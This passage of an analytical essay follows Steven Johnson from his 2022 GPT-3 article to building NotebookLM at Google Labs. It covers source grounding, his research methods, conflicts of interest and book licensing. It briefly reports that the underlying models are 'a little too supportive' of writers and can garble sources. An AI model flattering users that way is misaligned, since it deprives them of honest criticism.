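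Bender objects to comparing machines with people at all. Johnson had suggested that children may learn to talk in a similar way, by anticipating the next sound in adult speech. Altman made the comparison more crudely in a tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* reports her objection that people who exalt machines as like us end up belittling humans as mere machines. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender counts this computational metaphor among several ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people. She goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. On that view, asking who should teach the machines their values concedes too much, because it accepts the companies' description of what they are building.

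### What later progress settled

Johnson told Freethink that the article was the most controversial piece he had ever written and that its reception was "kind of a low point" in his career. People on Twitter called him naive and said he had fallen for the hype. He counters that he took the objections seriously, including hallucination and safety, and that the "one mistake" was to dismiss the models as stochastic parrots or "autocomplete on steroids".

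Johnson's defence works better against his critics on Twitter than against Bender. He treats "it is a parrot" and "it is not real" as one claim, but a person can accept the first and reject the second, because a program could understand nothing and still change how millions of people work. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's paper with Gebru, takes the effects of such programs seriously enough to warn about them.

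Johnson was right that the models matter. ChatGPT made language models famous seven months after his article, and they have since gone well beyond imitation. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, and the models wrote full proofs in ordinary language for people to grade, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are "remixing". The result does not show that training models to guess the next word was enough, because developers now also reward them for correct solutions during training.

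Correct proofs do not settle whether models understand. Bender holds that meaning depends on intentions and contact with the world, which correct output alone cannot supply. Much of mathematics can also be done by applying rules to symbols. Mitchell's objection is easier to test, since it implies that models trained on text should keep making mistakes about ordinary situations, and newer models make far fewer than GPT-3 did.

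Johnson's use of the word "understand" has wavered. In 2022 he wrote that he did not know whether GPT-3 showed a "glimmer" of general intelligence. Two years later he told The Vergecast, a technology podcast, that his article had argued that the models "understand what we're saying". In the same interview he said that a model does not understand a book in the sense that involves an inner life, but is "doing the thing that human understanding does". This last statement is the most careful of the three, and it brings him closer to Bender, since much of their remaining disagreement is about what "understand" should mean.

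The quality of a model is no evidence of whether its makers deserve trust, but the question matters more as models improve. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In 2025 the company removed the cap on investors' returns. Johnson's worry that a handful of people would make the decisions has held up well, and OpenAI's governance became a bigger story than he had expected when he pitched the article.

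### The offer from Google

Clay Bavor, who then ran the newly re-created Google Labs, and his colleague Josh Woodward had both read the article. They had been reading Johnson for years and knew about his search for the ideal writing software. By Johnson's account, Bavor suggested inviting him to give an inspirational talk, but Woodward proposed asking him to come and build the software himself, with a small team and Google's language models. They then called Johnson, who wasn't expecting to hear from them.

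Johnson had come close to describing the job in his newsletter that April. He had asked readers to imagine a person writing something new while consulting a version of GPT-3 trained only on the books and articles that person had read and everything they had written.

Google Labs wanted to involve outsiders from the start. A musician, for example, would help design a music product instead of reviewing it at the end. Johnson told The Vergecast that he was the "guinea pig" for this approach. *Where Good Ideas Come From* also recommends this kind of mixing between fields. Even so, he expected to build a prototype, meet some interesting people and see nothing come of it.

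Johnson started at Google on a Monday in the summer of 2022, aged 54. Apart from his own start-ups, he had never had what he considered a proper job. In *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*, a newsletter post of July 2026, he recalled driving to an office park in Mountain View, California, and finding it deserted because most people were still working from home. He was sitting in an empty cubicle, trying to get his account to work and wondering "have I made a terrible mistake?", when a robot rolled past his desk.

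Johnson said in Google's *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything* that the post was part-time at first. His title was "visiting scholar", which he admitted was enigmatic. By July 2023 he was Editorial Director of Google Labs, the title under his name in Martin and Johnson (2023), *Introducing NotebookLM*.

Gebru, one of the critics Johnson had quoted, had helped lead research on the ethics of AI at Google, his new employer, until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over the stochastic parrots paper. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

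### Journalism and the conflict of interest

In May 2023, on the day Google unveiled the tool he had been working on, Johnson told his newsletter readers that he had stopped writing journalism about "contemporary technology in other venues" to avoid any concern about a conflict of interest. He could still write about history, as he had two months earlier in a New York Times Magazine article on Thomas Midgley, the inventor behind leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. *Steven Johnson's latest, in this Sunday's New York Times Magazine* (2023) called the article essential.

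He made an exception for the newsletter. He would keep writing there about the Google tool, but only in posts that went to all subscribers, paying or not. He added that the opinions were his own, not Google's.

These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest. A Google employee will not be reporting on Google's rivals in newspapers, and nobody has to pay Johnson for news of his own product. The timing is also some evidence that the 2022 article had no such conflict, since Johnson says Google contacted him only after it appeared.

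But he still writes and speaks about AI in public. A newsletter essay on what language models are good for can help Google without mentioning any product, and readers can't easily separate the author's judgment from the employee's interest. The same is true of the interviews in which he defended the article. By 2025, the reporter who had weighed OpenAI's claims against Bender's in 2022 was a Google executive explaining why the doubters had been wrong. He may well be right, but his opinion now carries less weight. The rule also deprived newspaper readers of AI coverage by a reporter who had spent months with GPT-3, just after ChatGPT had made many people want to read about the subject.

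## Building NotebookLM and arguing for AI tied to chosen sources

Johnson's first task at Google Labs was to show a few engineers how a professional writer works. *Google's NotebookLM Aims to Be the Ultimate Writing Assistant* (Levy, 2023) quotes Josh Woodward describing the plan as "let's just watch him". According to *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025), four or five people working part-time then built the first prototype in six weeks. It was running by October 2022, and a colleague codenamed it Tailwind.

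Woodward demonstrated Project Tailwind at Google's developer conference in May 2023. The program used class notes to make a glossary of terms related to the computer scientist Grace Hopper. Johnson told his newsletter readers that the team wanted something close to "an efficient research assistant" rather than an "all-knowing oracle".

Branding consultants spent an afternoon helping the team find a proper name for the product, but Johnson recalled in *Notebooks And The Extended Mind* that their suggestions sounded nothing like Google names like Maps, Docs or Meet. He had always wanted to call it Notebook, but "Google Notebook" seemed too grand for an experiment with no users. Labs had just launched MusicLM, so in late May he emailed colleagues to propose NotebookLM, with LM standing for language model. He added that they could drop the last two letters if the product ever took off.

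Raiza Martin, the product manager, announced the new name with Johnson on 12 July 2023. At first only a small group of people in the United States could use NotebookLM, and it accepted only Google Docs. It opened to the American public that December. The team talked to users on a Discord server, and users' requests led to the first new features, including a way to save answers as notes.

Another Labs team made Audio Overviews, the feature that brought NotebookLM fame. Added in September 2024, it turns a user's documents into a conversation between two artificial podcast hosts. Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* reports that the team had an impressive demonstration but no product to put it in. Johnson told Freethink that the feature was the most viral thing he had ever been involved with, and *Saturday Night Live* made fun of it. When the engineers later let listeners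 interrupt with questions, the hosts sounded irritated, so "friendliness tuning" went on the list of bugs to fix.

In April 2025 the team extended Audio Overviews to more than 80 languages, and the number created each day doubled within two weeks. In July 2026 Woodward announced the tool's new name, Gemini Notebook, and said that more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations used it. The new name dropped the "LM", as Johnson had wanted, but added the name of Google's own model. The tool was also gaining the ability to write and run code, so that it could analyse data in users' sources as well as summarise them.

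### From a document to a cited answer

Johnson's team used the term "source grounding" for tying answers to a user's own documents. In one early test, Johnson used his "spark file" of stray ideas and asked about a half-remembered story involving Houdini and Arthur Conan Doyle.

To answer a question like this, the program searches the uploaded text for passages that seem relevant and sends them to the language model, along with the question and an instruction to rely on them. If the documents are short enough, it can send all of them. The model writes its answer by predicting one word after another, as usual, but with the supplied text included in its input. The program adds citations that link to the original passages.

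Johnson (2024), in *You Exist In The Long Context*, explained why this helps by distinguishing two kinds of memory. A model's long-term memory is what it learned in training, stored in the connections of its network. Its short-term memory is the context window, the text it can use while answering. GPT-3's window held about 1,500 words. By 2024 Google's Gemini could hold roughly 1.5 million, enough for all fourteen of Johnson's books and much else.

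Johnson compared the early language models to Henry Molaison, a patient who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953. Molaison could talk about the distant past, but his psychologist had to introduce herself at every visit. GPT-3 likewise contained a great deal of information about the world but soon lost anything its user had just told it.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had called language models a "blurry JPEG of the Web", after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Johnson accepted the comparison only for a model's long-term memory, which is what it retains from training. A model may retain little of a fact that appeared once or twice in its training text, but it can still produce a plausible sentence when asked about it. If the relevant page is in the context window, the model can take a name or date directly from it.

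Johnson also attributed the excitement over ChatGPT more to its longer memory, or context window, than to any advance in general intelligence. That explanation leaves out that OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings of its answers and that anyone could use it for free, both of which mattered a great deal.

In early 2024 Johnson gave Gemini the unpublished manuscript of *The Infernal Machine* and asked for four places where he had hinted at a future event while holding something back. Gemini picked out a passage in the preface about a suitcase in the basement of New York's police headquarters and the faint ticking of a clock, and connected it with the bombing of the building two hundred pages later. Johnson saw "something very close to human understanding", though without any inner life. But he had told the model what to look for, the ticking suitcase was an obvious clue, and the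 model's training data may have included accounts of the bombing. The test is better evidence that Gemini could find and quote a passage in a long book than that it had followed the plot.

Even with source grounding, the program may miss the relevant passage, and the model may garble accurate passages or fill gaps with material from its training. At the launch, Martin and Johnson wrote only that the method "does seem to reduce the risk" of hallucination, and they told users to check the answers against their sources.

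Citations make checking easy for people who can read the source. Johnson told Freethink that he had given the tool scans of handwritten French letters to Benjamin Franklin, which it could put in order and summarise in English in ten seconds. A biographer who doesn't read French would find this very useful but could check very little of it against the letters.

An answer can also be faithful to its sources and still mislead. Levy gave NotebookLM interviews with three Google employees and a company blog post, so its answers reflected what Google wanted people to think of NotebookLM. He had to keep telling it that he was not writing from the company's point of view.

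In a 2025 paper in the *Japanese Journal of Radiology*, Tozuka and other radiologists in Japan tested whether NotebookLM could stage lung cancer, which means judging how far it has spread. They gave it a summary of the staging guidelines and asked it to stage 100 invented patients from descriptions of their scans. It staged 86 correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o staged 39 correctly with the same guidelines and 25 without them.

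Both companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the tool works today. But NotebookLM got 14 patients wrong even though it had been given the guidelines. The guidelines also improved GPT-4o's results by much less than the difference between systems. This is some evidence against a prediction in Johnson's 2024 essay that the organisations that gain most from AI may be those with "the most artfully curated contexts" rather than those with the most powerful models.

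### Finding Maria Lebrado

Johnson's best example of his method comes from his research for a possible book on the California Gold Rush. Bill Wasik, his longtime editor at *The New York Times Magazine*, described the research in the magazine in June 2025. Johnson quoted and added to Wasik's account that month in a newsletter post, *Machine Readable*.

Johnson was considering the conflict between gold-seekers and the Native Americans of the Yosemite Valley. He had read all of two books on the period, H.W. Brands's *The Age of Gold* and *Discovery of the Yosemite* by Lafayette Bunnell, who belonged to the militia that rode into the valley in 1851. He gave NotebookLM Bunnell's text and the passages he had highlighted in Brands. Then he added two public-domain accounts of the people the militia had expelled, to find out whether the accounts were worth reading.

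Johnson told NotebookLM who he was, to give it some idea of the books he writes, and asked what the two new sources contained that the others lacked. According to NotebookLM's response, one of them, *The Ahwahneechees*, included short biographies of individuals, whereas Brands and Bunnell tended to present "a tribal mass". The names it listed included Maria Lebrado, a granddaughter of the Yosemite chief Teneiya.

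He asked for more about her and got nearly 600 words. The militia had forced her and 71 others out of the valley in March 1851. She later married a Mexican man who ran a pack train, and in the 1920s a white historian "discovered" her and presented her as the last of the original Yosemite Indians. She returned to the valley near the end of her life.

Johnson recognised a possible main character and thought of the film *Titanic*. The book could open with a woman of nearly 90 returning to the valley, then go back to her childhood. NotebookLM had supplied the facts, and building a book around them was Johnson's idea. He wrote afterwards that he still did not know whether she would work as a central character, but she gave him something to focus on while he read.

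NotebookLM had only Johnson's highlights from *The Age of Gold*, which were not enough to support its remark about how the whole book treats individuals. Johnson had read the book and could judge the remark, unlike a user who had uploaded excerpts from a book they hadn't read. Anyone who opened *The Ahwahneechees* would probably have come across Lebrado too, but NotebookLM brought her to Johnson's attention before he had committed to the subject.

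### Reading with a machine

In 2023, Levy worried that users in more of a hurry than Johnson might skip the reading and then the thinking. Johnson replied that if he wanted a unique take, the tool should help him reach it more easily, and perhaps make it more interesting. "Whose take would that now be?" Levy asked. He expected a continuing struggle between AI as a copilot and AI as an autopilot, and he expected the autopilot to be cheaper.

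In the Gold Rush case, the take was plainly Johnson's. It is less obvious whose take it is when someone starts from the themes NotebookLM suggests as soon as the documents load.

Stacy Schiff, the biographer of Cleopatra, objected to using AI to structure a book, comparing it to "enlisting someone to eat your hot fudge sundae for you". Johnson largely agreed. He enjoys inventing structures and considers it one of the things he does best, so he saw no sense in handing it over. He wrote that he was "still eating the sundae" and that the tool only helped him assemble the ingredients.

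Johnson once thought of starting the Gold Rush book a million years before the event and moving closer with each chapter, and he asked NotebookLM which events could fill the chapters. He also told Freethink that he asks it to suggest opening scenes for books he might write. Choosing among suggested scenes takes judgment, but it is not the same as thinking of one. Johnson says that all the key ideas in his Gold Rush research came from him or from the human authors he had collected, which is true of Lebrado but harder to say of a scene NotebookLM has proposed.

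The journalist Ezra Klein argued in an interview that people learn from a book by spending hours "grappling with the text" and making connections that change them, and that a summary removes those hours. He also called AI summaries "a disaster" because they are generated without knowledge of what he wanted to find out.

Johnson accepted the first argument. He wrote that nothing replaces reading the core texts, and that scholarship will get worse if people mainly use NotebookLM to avoid reading them. But nobody can read everything, and researchers have always used indexes and jacket copy to decide what to read. He wanted the tool to help him decide, with a summary written for his particular project.

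Johnson denied that Klein's other complaint showed a fault in the software's design, since users can explain their interests to the model, as he did at the start of the Gold Rush research. He suggests giving the tool a draft and a dozen new sources, asking for ten surprising connections, and then going back to read the sources. He says this is far better than unaided reading for chance discoveries, and "a thousand times more effective" than wandering around library stacks. His evidence is his own experience. Klein, however, values making connections for its effect on the reader, and a list of ten finished connections leaves the reader fewer to make, even if Johnson is right about the number of discoveries.

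Critics of AI warn of "cognitive offloading", in which people hand mental work to a machine and learn less. Johnson coined the phrase "cognitive uploading" for what a person can gain from AI, and argued on the podcast Future Around & Find Out for talking about that too. One reader of his essay on the idea described writing rules that make a chatbot ask him what a passage means instead of summarising it. The same model can evidently be used either to avoid mental work or to learn more. NotebookLM helps people who want to read by keeping the full text of every source one click away, but users still have to choose to open it.

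### Agreeable models and extended minds

Johnson wrote in *Machine Readable* that the models behind NotebookLM are "a little too supportive", and that a writer who wants criticism has to ask for it. He did not yet trust them to judge whether an approach was any good, so he used them to generate possibilities, which he judged himself.

Johnson thinks it unlikely that machines are close to sentience and says his colleagues at Labs almost never discuss the question. He is more interested in the extended mind, a theory the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They argue that when Otto looks up a museum's address, the notebook serves the same function as other people's memory, and so counts as part of his mind. Johnson thinks the pressing question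 is how to build tools of this kind that deepen understanding.

The comparison somewhat overstates AI's reliability. Otto reads the same words he wrote in his notebook, but a language model generates new ones, so it can misstate a correct source.

Johnson also sees AI as good news for the humanities. Writers turned out to be good at instructing language models because they can explain complicated ideas clearly. He adds that engineers now have to face questions that belonged to the humanities first, about bias, whether language alone can teach a machine how the world works, and how to give it a "moral compass."

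Johnson has raised such questions more often than he has answered them. He told Freethink that AI had problems of safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but he proposed no remedy there. His 2022 article on GPT-3 had discussed who should govern the technology in much more depth.

His interviewer also asked whether a machine might one day write a Steven Johnson book with one click. Johnson called this "an imaginable future". He said the fate of authors like him would then be "the least of our problems", because a machine that could research and write a 300-page history in ten minutes would be close to superintelligence, and all of society would have to change around it.

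### Selling books as sources

Meanwhile, he has been working on a way for authors to earn money from AI. In his 2024 essay, he predicted that experts could sell access to an AI grounded in their life's work. He ran into a legal obstacle himself when he made a public notebook of his articles on innovation. The articles came to about 30,000 words, but he could not legally share another quarter of a million words from three books.

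Johnson and Houghteling (2026, *Expert Intelligence*) announced Expert Intelligence on 27 August. It began with more than 100,000 ebooks from publishers including Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Bloomsbury. A reader who buys an eligible title from Google Play Books can add it to a notebook, combine it with other documents, ask questions about it, and turn it into quizzes or Audio Overviews. In one of their examples, a woman uploads her journal alongside *The New Menopause* to see how the book's advice applies to her. Venkatraman (2026, *Gemini Notebook makes hundreds of textbooks available to help students learn*) announced the addition of textbooks from OpenStax and S Chand in October.

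If the reader shares the notebook, everyone else has to buy a copy to use the book in it. That protects sales, but someone who already owns the paperback, or an ebook from another shop, must buy it again from Google.

*Google Launches Licensed Version of Applying AI to Individual eBooks* (Cader, 2026) described the scheme to the book trade as a licensed platform. Johnson wrote in September that it needed restrictions on training, sharing and attribution, and "most of all" payment for authors and publishers. The August announcement did not include a royalty rate or whether Google could train its models on the books, both of which authors need to know to judge the offer. Johnson is a Google executive and a Penguin Random House author, so he has an interest on both sides of the offer.

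Many writers already had reason to be wary. In July, three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google, Katz (2026) reported in *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*, the publishers allege that Google trained Gemini without permission on works supplied to services including Play Books, the shop that Expert Intelligence depends on. No court had yet ruled on the claims.

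In *Gemini Notebook now imports your Google Play Books titles*, Mehta (2026) suggested that the scheme might help Google placate authors and open negotiations over training. Paying authors when readers add their books to a notebook would not settle what, if anything, Google owes for books it has already used.
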